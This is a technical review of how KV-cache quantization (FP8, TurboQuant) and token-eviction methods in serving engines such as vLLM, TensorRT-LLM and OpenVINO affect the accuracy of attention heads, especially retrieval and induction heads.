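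FP8 formats are 8-bit floating-point numbers. The common E4M3 variant has one sign bit, four exponent bits and three fraction bits. Its levels lie further apart for larger numbers, so within the format's normal range the rounding error stays below about 6 percent of the number itself, and a channel with values around 20 doesn't make neighbouring channels less precise. Kurtić, Goin and Marques explain in *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant* that the FP8 setting in vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine, stores the cache in FP8 and also computes attention in FP8, with rounded queries. Simulating this setting by rounding only the cached keys and values would therefore miss part of the error.

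*TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) compresses only the stored cache entries, and vLLM converts them back to 16 bits before it computes attention. The quantizer records each vector's length and multiplies the vector by a random rotation matrix, which spreads large channels over all coordinates. Every coordinate then follows nearly the same bell curve, whatever the original vector was, so one precomputed set of levels fits them all. For 2 bits and a vector of length 1 with $d$ coordinates, the levels are $\pm 0.453/\sqrt{d}$ and $\pm 1.51/\sqrt{d}$. To read a cache entry, the engine looks up the stored levels and reverses the rotation. The squared error is about 36 percent of the vector's squared length at 1 bit, 11.7 percent at 2, 3 percent at 3 and 0.9 percent at 4.

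These levels minimize the error in the vector, but they make its dot products with queries too small. At 1 bit, the estimated score is on average $2/\pi$, or 64 percent, of the true one. By the same reasoning, scores shrink by about 12 percent at 2 bits and 1 percent at 4 bits. This also shrinks the gaps between scores, so the softmax spreads attention too evenly. Zandieh and colleagues therefore offer a second version that uses one of each coordinate's bits to store a rough sketch of the remaining error. Its scores are correct on average, though individual scores still have errors.

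Rotation only partly removes the error that a large channel causes, because it preserves the vector's length, and rounding error grows with that length. In their LongBench tests, Zandieh and colleagues treated outlier channels separately. In the 2.5-bit setting, 32 channels got 3 bits and the other 96 got 2. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.44 in that setting, and 50.06 both at 3.5 bits and with the full cache. In a needle-in-a-haystack test with texts of 4,000 to 104,000 tokens, the model did as well with a quarter of the cache memory as with all of it.

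### How a rounding error reaches a head

Let $k_i'$ be the rounded key of token $i$. Its score changes by $\delta_i = q \cdot (k_i' - k_i)/\sqrt{d}$, and its weight becomes

$$a_i' = \frac{a_i\, e^{\delta_i}}{\sum_j a_j\, e^{\delta_j}} .$$

*Tailoring the Quantization Space for 1-Bit KV Cache Compression* (2026) points out that the dot product multiplies the rounding error in each key channel by the query's entry in that channel, so the same error can be harmless in one channel and serious in another. *Kitty* (2025) reports this pattern for Qwen3-8B, consistent across the query heads that share a KV head. *Dual-QK* (2026) rounds keys to 2 bits but keeps 16 bits for the channel with the largest expected query entries, the first 64 tokens and the latest 256 tokens.

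The effect of rounding error on the attention weights depends on how far apart the scores were before rounding. In both rows below, rounding lowers the higher score by half a point and raises the lower one by half a point.

| Exact scores | Exact weights | Rounded scores | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 and 7.0 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 7.5 and 7.5 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 8.0 and 3.0 | 0.993 and 0.007 | 7.5 and 3.5 | 0.982 and 0.018 |

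Storing the cache at low precision can erase a head's preference between tokens with close attention scores, but it hardly changes a head that scores one token far above the rest. An induction head would be vulnerable when the current word has occurred several times before, each time with a different continuation. So would a head that has to select one of two names. This is an inference from the softmax, not a measured result for either kind of head.

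Errors of this size are plausible at the precisions engineers use. By Zandieh and colleagues' estimates for the unbiased version, with 128 numbers per key, the typical error in a dot product is 0.037 times the product of the two vectors' lengths at 3 bits and 0.019 times at 4 bits. If that product divided by $\sqrt{d}$ is 25, the typical score error is 0.94 at 3 bits and 0.48 at 4 bits. If two tokens' errors are independent and normally distributed, a one-point gap between their scores reverses in about 23 percent of cases at 3 bits and 7 percent at 4 bits, and a five-point gap almost never does. The stored key keeps the same error for the rest of the request, so a head whose queries stay similar from step to step repeats the same mistake.

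The closest test is *HeadQ* (Ruiz Williams, 2026), a single-author preprint on six models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Ruiz Williams replaced cached keys with rounded ones and tested what predicted the change in a head's attention weights. The size of the error in the stored keys was a poor predictor, with rank correlations between 0.03 and 0.38. The error in the attention scores, after subtracting the shift common to all tokens, had a correlation of 0.99 or above in five of the models but only 0.70 in the sixth, Pythia-160M. Ruiz Williams traced the lower correlation to cases where 3-bit rounding changed which token received the most attention, mostly in heads that concentrate on few tokens. This is consistent with the top tokens having nearly equal scores, and it suggests that concentrated attention doesn't protect a head from rounding errors if two tokens share that attention.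 The effect was much weaker in the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter Pythia models, and the experiments didn't single out heads with known functions.

In long contexts, rounding errors can also shift attention from the target to the many other tokens, an effect missing from the two-token example. Suppose a head's target scores 10 points above each of 10,000 other tokens, which gives the target 0.69 of the attention. Now suppose rounding adds independent, normally distributed errors to the other tokens' scores, with mean zero and a standard deviation of one point. Because of the exponential, a positive error raises a token's weight by more than an equal negative error lowers it. The combined weight of the other tokens before normalization therefore grows by a factor of about 1.65, and the target's share of attention falls to 0.57.

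The effect of rounding the cached values depends on how widely a head spreads its attention. If the errors of different tokens are unrelated, the squared error in the output is roughly $\sum_i a_i^2$ times the squared error of each value, where $a_i$ is the attention weight on token $i$. Ruiz Williams checked this approximation against exact output errors on Qwen2 (rank correlation 0.98). A head that puts all its attention on one token takes on that token's whole rounding error, while a head that spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens ends up with about a tenth as much. A sharply focused retrieval head is therefore well protected against rounded keys but gets the full error of the value it copies. With TurboQuant at 4 bits, this error is about 9 percent of the value's length and points in a nearly random direction, so little of it should lower the correct next token's logit.

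### TurboQuant on large models

Kurtić and colleagues tested TurboQuant in vLLM on four models: Llama-3.3-70B, two versions of Qwen3-30B, and MiniMax-M2.7, which has over 200 billion parameters. They tested retrieval with MRCR, in which a long conversation contains several near-identical requests and the model has to reproduce the answer to one of them. The table shows the results for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B, averaged over context lengths up to 256,000 tokens.

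| Format | Bits per key / value entry | Share of the 16-bit cache, by bits alone | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 (16-bit) | 16 / 16 | 100% | 45.8 |
| FP8 | 8 / 8 | 50% | 43.1 |
| TurboQuant | 8 / 4 | 38% | 43.0 |
| TurboQuant | 4 / 4 | 25% | 42.3 |
| TurboQuant | 3 / 4 | 22% | 33.5 |
| TurboQuant | 3 / 3 | 19% | 31.2 |

Memory use falls by less than the bit width does. For example, the 4-bit variant gives up to 3.4 times the capacity, so the same tokens take up at least 29 percent of the original memory.

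The first four scores differ by little more than the noise between repetitions. The large drop comes with 3-bit keys: with values kept at 4 bits, going from 4-bit to 3-bit keys lowers the score by 8.8 points. Going from 4-bit to 3-bit values then lowers it by another 2.3. Llama-3.3-70B shows the same drop on a smaller scale, from about 52 to 48.6. This is consistent with the damage coming mainly from heads attending to the wrong tokens and less from blurred content. Kurtić and colleagues found the losses on Qwen3-30B concentrated between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, which would fit the growing weight of the background. But MRCR also forces the model to choose between close candidates, so the scores can't separate the two explanations. The study measured answers and didn't examine any heads.

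The tests of long reasoning covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and programming. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B kept over 98 percent of its accuracy with FP8 or with 8-bit keys and 4-bit values, and 96 percent with 4-bit keys and values. With 3-bit keys, it lost about 20 points on the hardest sets, AIME25 and LiveCodeBench, and about 4 on the easier MATH500. MiniMax-M2.7 lost up to about 8 points with 3-bit keys. Zandieh and colleagues had found no loss at 3.5 bits, but they tested an 8-billion-parameter model on LongBench, whose answers are mostly short. Kurtić and colleagues argue that such benchmarks don't stress a quantized cache enough.

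### Cached and uncached runs at half precision

Even an unquantized cache may not reproduce the output of a run without a cache. The result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms, and an engine that reads keys from the cache adds the terms in a different order from one that recomputes the whole text at every step. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared the two at 16 bits (FP16) on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. All 31,500 pairs of answers to GSM8K problems differed somewhere, even when the model always picked the most probable token. At 32 bits, on 600 problems per model, no token differed.

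The 32-bit result is good evidence that rounding causes the difference between the two runs, but the size of that difference is uncertain. Chodavarapu and Xu report a divergence between the runs' predictions of around 11 in their main experiment, which would make the predictions almost unrelated. In the comparison with 32 bits, they report only 0.11, with about 1 percent of tokens changed. They also put the rounding error in the underlying sums at 0.036 percent, and it is hard to see how an error that small could leave Mistral's internal vectors nearly unrelated after the first layer, as they report. The models answered between 1 and 7 percent of the problems correctly, whereas Liu and colleagues measured 13.5 percent for Llama-2-7B and 38.4 percent for an earlier Mistral-7B, both with a 16-bit cache. Chodavarapu and Xu attribute the low scores to a 128-token limit on answers and to the prompt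 format. Their evidence that the error is in the cache is also indirect, because they patched the residual stream, which didn't restore the uncached output, but never patched the cache itself.

It is safer to conclude that turning on caching at 16 bits can change a small share of tokens. Comparing a quantized cache with an uncached 32-bit run, a common setting for interpretability experiments, therefore measures this effect together with the effect of quantization.

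### Explanations under quantized weights

Researchers have studied explanations more in models with quantized weights (the learned matrices) than in models with a quantized cache. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used a version of the retrieval score to pick out heads that attend to the right name in the Mary-and-John task. They rounded only those heads' query, key, value and output matrices to 4 bits. They then measured how much less the heads pushed towards the right name, and how much the model's final preference for that name fell in logits, the raw scores from which the model computes its next-token probabilities.

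In Pythia-410M, quantizing ten heads with a deliberately crude scale reduced their direct contribution by 1.70 logits, but the model's preference fell by only 0.54 because other parts of the network compensated. With better scales and a direct loss of about half a logit, the share of the loss that reached the output rose unevenly across the Pythia models, from 55 percent in Pythia-410M to 91 percent in Pythia-12B. In the OPT family, it rose from 41 percent at 125 million parameters to 98 percent at 6.7 billion. Good 4-bit scales often did little damage. In Pythia-2.8B, for example, Gupta and colleagues could not reach their target loss of half a logit by quantizing any number of heads, so they used 170.

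Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, compared whole circuits in BLIP-VQA and LLaVA before and after rounding the weights to 4 bits. They ranked components by activation patching on 672 pairs of images, each with a question whose answer differs between the two images. Judging by the overlap scores, about 22 of the 25 most important components stayed in the top 25, but only 5 to 7 of the 25 least important stayed in the bottom 25. Accuracy on three question-answering sets fell by about 2 to 3 points. Rankings among unimportant components are bound to be noisy, but noise doesn't fully explain the change, because pruning half the weights preserved more of that ranking. All the components were in the image encoder, which processes an image in one pass and has no KV cache, or in the part that connects it to the language model.

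Other results vary with what the researchers measured. Gupta and colleagues cite two studies. Singh and Sajjad (2025) found that the number of inactive neurons stays stable at 4 and 8 bits. Duan (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal vectors into separate features, and found that 18.7 percent of the active features in Gemma-2-2B deteriorated at 7 bits even though the model's perplexity improved.

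None of these figures carries over to the cache. Rounding a head's weights changes its queries, keys and values for every token, in the prompt and after it, and the altered matrices are the same for every prompt. KIVI and TurboQuant leave the matrices exact and introduce error when the engine stores an entry, so the head's queries have no rounding error until its inputs start to differ from those in the unrounded model. The cache error also depends on the text, because a KIVI scale covers whichever 32 tokens share a group. A head that still picks out the right name after Gupta and colleagues have rounded its weights may fail to do so in a long conversation where rounding the keys gives two names the same attention score.

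## Which of these methods do served models use?

The operator, whoever runs a model for its users, sets the cache format when starting the engine. Most engines leave the cache unquantized by default. The table below draws on vLLM's option list, the cache guide of SGLang, another open-source serving engine, and NVIDIA's *KV Cache System* and *Quantization* for TensorRT-LLM, its engine for its own GPUs. It also uses Debian's manual page for llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on their own computers, and OpenVINO's *Long context optimizations for LLM models* for OpenVINO, Intel's inference toolkit.

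| Engine | Cache format if the operator sets nothing | Lower-precision formats on offer |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | the model's own, usually 16-bit | FP8, 8-bit and 4-bit integers, NVFP4 (a 4-bit floating-point format), TurboQuant |
| SGLang | BF16 (16-bit) | FP8, experimental 4-bit formats |
| TensorRT-LLM | whatever the model's configuration specifies | FP8, NVFP4 |
| llama.cpp | FP16 | 8-bit, 5-bit and 4-bit |
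| OpenVINO | 8-bit integer | 4-bit |

### Is cache quantization a default?

In the 2026 workshop abstract *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou call cache quantization "a production default" in vLLM, TensorRT-LLM and SGLang. The documentation doesn't support this for vLLM or SGLang, where operators have to enable cache quantization. Xu and colleagues may mean that operators usually enable it, but the abstract gives no usage figures.

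*The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, by Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues at AWS and Red Hat, concludes that FP8 is "ready to be the default starting point" for many long-context deployments. This recommendation to operators is the closest thing to support from the developers' side, but vLLM's setting remains "auto", which keeps the model's own precision.

There are exceptions that apply by default. vLLM gives DeepSeek-V3.2 an FP8 cache unless the operator requests BF16. OpenVINO rounds the cache to 8 bits for every model. In TensorRT-LLM, the checkpoint (the downloaded model files) can enable an FP8 cache. NVIDIA says operators can turn it on manually for checkpoints that don't enable it by default, which implies that some do.

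Operators with long prompts have the strongest reason to choose FP8, which halves the size of the cache. Kübler and colleagues found that FP8 raised the output rate of Llama-3.1-8B on an H100 by 15 percent when it served eight requests at a time, each with about 20,000 input tokens. For a single request, FP8 made decoding faster only beyond about 7,000 tokens of context. A service that mostly handles short chats therefore gains little speed from FP8, though the memory savings may still be useful.

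Even with FP8 switched on, heads in the same model may read caches stored at different precisions. Some models combine layers that attend to the whole context with sliding-window layers, which attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, Kübler and colleagues recommend leaving the sliding-window layers' caches in BF16, because they are so small that quantizing them takes more time than it saves. vLLM also lets operators exempt individual layers by layer number.

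### Why "FP8" is an incomplete description

Two deployments with the same cache format can give very different answers. Kübler and colleagues ran a needle test at 128,000 tokens on Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100. Accuracy fell from 91 percent with BF16 to 13 percent with FP8. They traced the loss to the last step of attention, where the head adds up the weighted values of all past tokens. The hardware's FP8 circuits lose precision in sums with 100,000 terms or more. After the developers changed how the software computes these sums, accuracy returned to 89 percent. The newer Blackwell GPUs don't have the problem.

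A result for "FP8 in vLLM" therefore needs to be reported with the engine version, the GPU and the attention kernel (the low-level code that computes attention).

Accuracy can also depend on how the cached numbers are scaled. An FP8 format covers a limited range, so the engine divides the numbers by a scale before storing them. vLLM and SGLang both use a scale of 1.0 by default, and SGLang warns that this may hurt accuracy. vLLM's *Quantized KV Cache* recommends calibrating the scales on a sample of real text. Operators who do so can also give each KV head its own scale; otherwise, all heads in a layer share one. Kübler and colleagues tested the uncalibrated setting as the worst case. Most models lost little accuracy, but Kimi-K2.5, which uses a different attention kernel, scored slightly lower at every context length.

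There are also two common FP8 formats. E4M3, described earlier, has three fraction bits. E5M2 has only two, so it rounds more coarsely, but it covers a much wider range (up to 57,344, by SGLang's figures, against 240 for E4M3). In vLLM, the setting "fp8" means E4M3, and operators must specify E5M2 to get it. Xu and colleagues call E5M2 "standard" and used it for their result on refusals under vLLM, but operators who follow the usual instructions get E4M3.

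The 4-bit formats are riskier, and easy tests can hide the loss in accuracy, as with TurboQuant at 3 bits. SGLang publishes scores for three large models with an experimental 4-bit cache that uses about 28 percent as much memory as BF16. GPT-OSS-120B solved 92 percent of the GSM8K school problems with BF16, FP8 and the 4-bit cache alike. On the AIME25 competition problems, it scored 75 percent with BF16, 77 with FP8 and 35 with the 4-bit cache. Qwen3-235B fell from 77 to 60 percent on the same test.

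### NVIDIA's warning about Qwen2.5

*FP8 KV Cache*, part of NVIDIA's guide to its engine for embedded devices, warns that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model researchers use often, and its vision-language version lose significant accuracy with an 8-bit (FP8) cache. NVIDIA attributes the loss to very large values in the last layer's cache and says the same thing happens in other frameworks. It advises operators to test their own model and fall back on FP16 if accuracy drops.

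The arithmetic makes the explanation plausible. NVIDIA's tool finds the largest absolute number in a layer's cached keys or values and divides it by 448, the largest number E4M3 can hold, to get the scale. If that number is 1,000, the scale is about 2.23, and the highest E4M3 levels, which are 32 apart, are about 71 apart in the original units. A key channel that varies between 900 and 1,000 from one token to the next would be rounded to either 929 or 1,000, while an entry of 0.5 in the same layer would be off by less than 0.02. Rounding therefore removes most of the differences between tokens in the large channels but preserves them in the ordinary ones, which degrades a head if its queries rely on the large channels.

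If the last layer is the whole cause, the damage to other heads should be limited. A last-layer head affects only the prediction of the next token, because no later head uses its output. Heads in earlier layers would keep their normal inputs until the model produced a different token and continued from it. A copying head in the middle of Qwen2.5-7B could then work as before while the answers got worse. NVIDIA hasn't published a layer-by-layer test of this. The obvious test is to keep only the last layer at 16 bits, which is possible with vLLM's option to exempt layers.

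### Dropping a stored prefix

Many requests begin with the same text, such as a developer's instructions to a chatbot. Engines can save the keys and values for this shared beginning, called the prefix, and reuse them in later requests. Engine documentation also uses "eviction" for deleting these saved keys and values, which doesn't change what a head can read.

According to NVIDIA, TensorRT-LLM by default stores the cache in blocks that each cover a fixed number of consecutive tokens. When a new request arrives, the engine looks for stored blocks whose tokens match the start of the prompt. When it needs space for a new block, it discards the block with the lowest priority, on a scale from 0 to 100. If several blocks tie, it discards the one that has gone unused the longest. If the operator has set aside CPU memory, the engine first copies the block there and can fetch it back later.

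If the engine has discarded the blocks for the developer's instructions, it recomputes their keys and values from the text in the next request. Every head can still attend to every token, and the user only waits longer for the first word. The recomputed entries may show the kind of rounding differences that Chodavarapu and Xu studied.

In sliding-window layers, TensorRT-LLM frees blocks once they leave the layer's window, so heads in that layer lose access to the old tokens. The window is part of the model's design, so a researcher who runs the model as published will see the same limit on those heads, which is 128 tokens in gpt-oss-20b. The research run and the served model differ only if one of them ignores the window.

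### Eviction within a request

TensorRT-LLM includes RocketKV, a method that permanently deletes tokens from the cache during a request, but the operator has to turn it on. NVIDIA's *Sparse Attention in TensorRT LLM* lists it among three supported algorithms for reading only part of the cache. *RocketKV* (2025) describes two stages, in which the engine first permanently evicts prompt tokens and then, at each decoding step, selects some of the remaining tokens for the heads to read. A token can therefore be missing for one step and available at the next, or missing for the rest of the answer.

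The example configuration in NVIDIA's *Sparse Attention* keeps 2,048 prompt tokens, which is about 26 percent of an 8,000-token prompt and 1.6 percent of a 128,000-token one. Kang and Yoo tested far smaller budgets of 32 or 128 tokens per head. The *RocketKV* paper gives a reason for larger budgets. With Mistral-7B on questions about scientific papers, four earlier methods lost much of their accuracy below 1,024 tokens, while an ideal selection of the most-attended tokens lost almost none with 256. A small budget could be enough if the engine could predict which tokens the heads would attend to most.

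TensorRT-LLM also offers Skip Softmax, which NVIDIA presents as a way to process long prompts faster without retraining. It skips blocks of tokens whose match scores are too low to matter for the current query, but keeps them in the cache, where later queries can still read them. NVIDIA reports nearly unchanged accuracy when the engine skips about half the blocks.

OpenVINO ships a version of H2O. According to OpenVINO's *KVCache Token Eviction Algorithm*, after processing the whole prompt, the engine limits the cache to 672 tokens by default: the first 32, the most recent 128, and up to 512 others with the highest accumulated attention. For a prompt of 16,000 tokens, that is about 4 percent. The engine evicts whole blocks, so it can discard a token that a head attends to strongly if the token's neighbours scored low. OpenVINO warns that accuracy may suffer, and according to its *Efficient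 LLM Serving*, its model server leaves eviction off unless the operator configures it.

vLLM's cache settings include no way to evict tokens within a request. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *vToken*, explain why it is awkward to add. vLLM allocates memory in blocks, typically of 16 tokens, and can release a block only when all its tokens are gone. Eviction methods such as H2O delete scattered tokens. When Gao and colleagues added an H2O-like rule to vLLM and ran Llama-3.1-8B with 16,000 tokens of context, most blocks ended up at least half empty, and 40 to 60 percent of the allocated space was wasted. An operator who adopted this would lose tokens without getting all the memory back.

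The integration also took more than 500 lines of changes across the engine's core modules. Gao and colleagues' solution, vToken, packs the surviving tokens into fewer blocks and lets developers add a new eviction rule in under 50 lines. It remains a research system, and Gao and colleagues prefer vLLM's ordinary full cache whenever memory isn't the bottleneck. SnapKV and most other per-head methods are also found in research code, such as NVIDIA's KVPress library.

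### What closed providers disclose

For models available only through a company's service, public documents rarely show which cache settings are used. The best evidence comes from a 2026 audit, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, which examined the documentation of seven model developers and six companies that host models. It tested whether an outsider could connect a published safety evaluation to the system that answers users. To pass, a provider had to identify the exact version it had evaluated, show through its interface which version was answering, and explain which changes in behaviour would lead it to repeat the evaluation or narrow its earlier claims. None of the 13 providers met all three requirements.

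The audit also included four small probes. Behaviour varied between endpoints serving DeepSeek V3, between languages within one deployment, and over 30 days of repeated identical tests. Models also varied in how they steered away from unsafe requests without refusing. A quantized cache could contribute to differences between hosts of the same open model, but so could system prompts, moderation filters or quantized weights, and the audit could not separate these causes. The audit covers only what providers publish, so a provider may keep careful internal records and still fail. A provider could also pass without disclosing its cache precision, because none of the three requirements mentions the cache.

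### Which settings a finding is likely to meet

Open models are most often served with a 16-bit cache that contains every token, at least where operators keep the defaults of vLLM, SGLang or llama.cpp. The most likely alternative is 8-bit rounding, which is already the default for DeepSeek-V3.2 in vLLM and for models in OpenVINO. Operators have the most reason to use it with long prompts, where retrieval heads matter most. Someone who wants to know whether a retrieval head still works in a served model should therefore test FP8 first, with the scales and engine version that the operator uses.

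Eviction within a request affects users only where an operator has turned it on. The settings to reproduce are then those of RocketKV in TensorRT-LLM and the H2O variant in OpenVINO, whose budgets and block sizes differ from those in most papers. Results for SnapKV with 128 tokens per head apply to a configuration that operators could adopt, mainly by porting research code. For a closed model, only the provider can say whether eviction is on and with which settings.

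## Do retrieval and induction heads still do their jobs when tokens are evicted?

A head can't copy from a token that the engine has deleted, so retrieval and induction heads still work only if the engine keeps the tokens they need. Eviction rules that treat all heads alike often delete those tokens, as the needle-in-a-haystack scores of H2O and SnapKV showed.

To avoid this, some compression methods use head-level findings to choose which heads keep all or most of their tokens, and cut the cache of the others. Their results also test those findings. If only a minority of heads needs distant tokens, protecting those heads should preserve the model's answers, and protecting randomly chosen heads shouldn't help.

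### RazorAttention: protecting heads by their induction score

*RazorAttention* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) builds on the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues described. It feeds the model a few thousand random tokens, repeated four times, and gives each head an induction score and an echo score. It measures induction much as Yin and Steinhardt did. The echo score is the head's attention to an earlier occurrence of the current token, such as the first "vintage" in "vintage cars … vintage" when the model reaches the second. The method keeps every token for the 14 percent of heads with the highest induction scores and the 1 percent with the highest echo scores.

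The unprotected heads, which make up 85 percent of the total, keep the first four tokens, one artificial entry and the most recent fifth of the text, or the most recent 4,000 tokens if that is more. With a very long prompt, the engine therefore stores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 32 percent of the cache. With a prompt of 8,000 tokens, the unprotected heads still keep half the prompt, so the test is milder.

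The compensation token is an artificial entry with the average key $\bar k$ and average value of the $N$ tokens that the head has lost. The engine counts it $N$ times, so its weight before normalization is $N e^{q\cdot \bar k}$. This equals the lost tokens' combined weight if they all had the same match score. But suppose a head has lost 1,000 tokens, one with a score of 10 and the rest with a score of 0. Their combined weight was about 23,000, nearly all of it from the high-scoring target. The compensation token's weight is 1,010, and the target contributes a thousandth of its value. It can therefore replace many tokens that each received a little attention, but not one token that held a needed fact. The averaged entries that Kang and Yoo added to SnapKV are similar.

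On a question-answering task with long documents, Qwen1.5-7B scored 46.9 with the full cache and 40.8 when every head kept only the latest 4,000 tokens. Restoring the full cache to heads selected by their scores on random tokens raised the result to 45.5, while restoring it to randomly chosen heads gave 40.7. The selection on random tokens therefore identified heads that a realistic task needed. This is good evidence that the finding about induction heads carries over to a compressed cache, though it comes from only one task and one model.

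Heads that rank well below the strongest induction heads also matter. In a needle test on the same model, Tang and colleagues always protected 1 percent of heads for their echo scores and varied the share protected for their induction scores. The model scored 69.5 with 5 percent protected for induction, 78.4 with 8 percent, 84.6 with 11 percent and 86.6 with 14 percent, against 87.1 with the full cache. Protecting only the top few percent, about as many heads as Wu and colleagues counted as retrieval heads, would have lowered the score by more than 17 points.

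The role of the echo heads is less clear. Protecting them noticeably improved retrieval in Llama-2-7B, and Tang and colleagues suggest that induction heads may depend on them. But the induction mechanism, as Olsson and colleagues describe it, doesn't explain the improvement. In that mechanism, the induction head relies on an earlier head that attends to the immediately preceding token, which every head keeps among its recent tokens. An echo head attends to an earlier copy of the current token, which may be thousands of tokens back.

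In models with grouped-query attention, the method protects a whole group if any head in it qualifies. With groups of four, as in Llama-3-8B, it would protect about 48 percent of KV heads if 15 percent of query heads qualified and were scattered at random.

The advantage of protecting a head's cache is that it doesn't require knowing the question in advance. Tang and colleagues added two unrelated sentences to an 8,000-token document, then asked about each in turn. With SnapKV, which had trimmed the cache for the first question, the model failed to answer the second. It failed to answer either with H2O, and answered both with RazorAttention, using about 30 percent of the cache. This is a single example, but the result follows from the design, since the protected heads can still attend to the whole document.

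### DuoAttention: choosing heads by the effect of eviction

High attention to a distant token doesn't prove that the model needs it. *DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls a head a retrieval head if the model's output changes significantly when that head can read only the opening and the most recent tokens. It calls the remaining heads streaming heads. StreamingLLM limits every head to the opening and most recent tokens.

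To find the retrieval heads, they give each KV head a gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which mixes the head's normal output with its output under the restricted cache:

$$o = \alpha\, o_{\text{full}} + (1-\alpha)\, o_{\text{streaming}} .$$

Every gate starts at 1, and training changes only the gates, not the model's weights. The model reads long texts containing ten random 32-word passkeys and has to repeat them. The training loss is the squared difference between the final internal vectors of the gated model and the full model during recall, plus 0.05 times the sum of all gates. The second term pushes every gate towards 0, so a gate stays high only if lowering it would disturb the recall. After 2,000 steps, the heads with the highest gates are classed as retrieval heads and keep every token. In the LongBench tests, the other heads kept only the first 64 tokens and the most recent 256.

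Xiao and colleagues protected half of the KV heads in Llama-3-8B from eviction, and a quarter of the heads in Llama-2-7B, where every head has its own keys and values. On LongBench, the Llama-3 model scored 40.21, compared to 40.08 with the full cache and 35.76 for H2O with the same amount of memory. The Llama-2 model scored 34.49, compared to 37.52 with the full cache and 26.84 for H2O.

On Llama-2, DuoAttention came closer to the full cache on retrieval than on summarising. It scored 47.3 on an English passage-retrieval task, against 19.5 for H2O and 50.9 for the full cache. On a dialogue-summarising task, it scored 33.1, below both H2O (39.7) and the full cache (42.1). One possible reason is that the gates were trained only on passkey recall, so they didn't learn to protect heads that matter for summarising but not for copying. When Xiao and colleagues trained the gates on ordinary text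 instead, the gates selected heads that were worse for passkey retrieval. They explain that nearby words are enough to predict most tokens, so ordinary text rarely shows which heads need distant ones.

The LongBench result also partly reflects when the cache was cut. Xiao and colleagues processed prompts in chunks of up to 32,000 tokens and cut the streaming heads' cache after each chunk. The average LongBench prompt has between about 1,200 and 18,400 words, depending on the task, so most prompts fit in one chunk, where the streaming heads can read everything that came before. These heads lost the middle of the prompt only for its last 50 tokens, which the model processed as if it had generated them, and for the answer. By then, later tokens could already hold information that the streaming heads had read from the middle. The needle tests are harder in this respect because they go up to about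 a million tokens, so the streaming heads lost tokens while the model was still reading, but the Llama-3 model still found the needle.

### Smaller budgets: HeadKV and CompressKV

RazorAttention and DuoAttention keep the complete cache for some heads, so memory use still grows with the prompt. HeadKV limits every head's cache but gives more space to the important heads. In *Not All Heads Matter*, Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024) argue that the retrieval score of Wu and colleagues is a poor basis for choosing those heads, because almost 70 percent of heads score zero and the test involves no reasoning. In their version of the test, the needle contains a wrong answer, the right answer and a fact that decides between them. For example, the model might have to work out whether John or Mary is younger and then name that person's favourite thing. When any token of the right answer is among the few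 a head attends to most, the head's score increases in proportion to its attention weight on that token.

The engine then moves part of each head's budget into a common pool and divides it among the heads in proportion to their scores. Suppose a model has 1,024 heads with 128 tokens each, and half of the budget goes into the pool. Every head keeps at least 64 tokens, and the pool holds 65,536. A head with 1 percent of the total score gets about 655 more. Within its budget, each head keeps the tokens that SnapKV would choose for it. Fu and colleagues tried eight pool sizes and report the best result, which favours their method somewhat.

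*CompressKV* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses important heads to select tokens for the other heads, to keep query heads that share a KV head with a retrieval head from outweighing it in the selection. The method adds up each head's attention to the whole answer whenever the model produces a correct answer token, and the heads with the highest totals are called semantic retrieval heads. In each layer, the top four choose which tokens all the heads keep, and even the retrieval heads lose most of their tokens. Layers where eviction disturbs the output more keep more tokens.

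The table compares the four methods' average LongBench scores with those of a rule that treats all heads alike. The studies used different sets of tasks, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Method and model | What the cache keeps | Full cache | With selected heads | All heads alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RazorAttention, Qwen1.5-7B | everything for 15% of heads, at least 4,000 recent tokens for the rest | 36.0 | 35.9 | 34.2 (H2O) |
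| DuoAttention, Llama-3-8B | 50% | 40.1 | 40.2 | 35.8 (H2O) |
| DuoAttention, Llama-2-7B | 25% | 37.5 | 34.5 | 26.8 (H2O) |
| HeadKV, Llama-3-8B | 128 tokens per head on average, about 1.5% | 32.9 | 32.0 | 26.4 (SnapKV) |
| CompressKV, Llama-3.1-8B | 256 tokens per layer on average, about 3% | 49.1 | 46.7 | 45.2 (SnapKV) |

Selecting heads helps in every row, but the methods differ in how much they depend on the exact heads. In CompressKV, the exact heads make little difference. On Mistral-7B with 256 tokens, SnapKV scored 43.76. Using the top four heads in each layer to select tokens raised this to 44.96, and adjusting the layer budgets raised it to 45.43. Using 24 heads per layer still gave 44.30, only about 0.7 points below the score with four.

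All four methods build their lists of heads from copying or question-answering tests on a prompt. When a model reasons at length, most of the cache may hold the model's own output, and other heads may matter. Another method, RLKV, uses reinforcement learning to find the heads needed for reasoning.

### What the compressors' success shows about heads

On the tested tasks, the model did not need the unprotected heads to read the whole context while it wrote its answer. That supports the view that a minority of heads does most of the long-range retrieval. But the scores don't measure whether the model reaches its answers in the same way as before, or whether the heads researchers identified still do that retrieval.

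Even when a head's own cache is protected from eviction, its queries pick up errors from unprotected heads in earlier layers. A retrieval head with a complete cache may therefore attend to different tokens than it does when every head has a complete cache. This is easy to measure by recording the head's retrieval score with the compressed cache.

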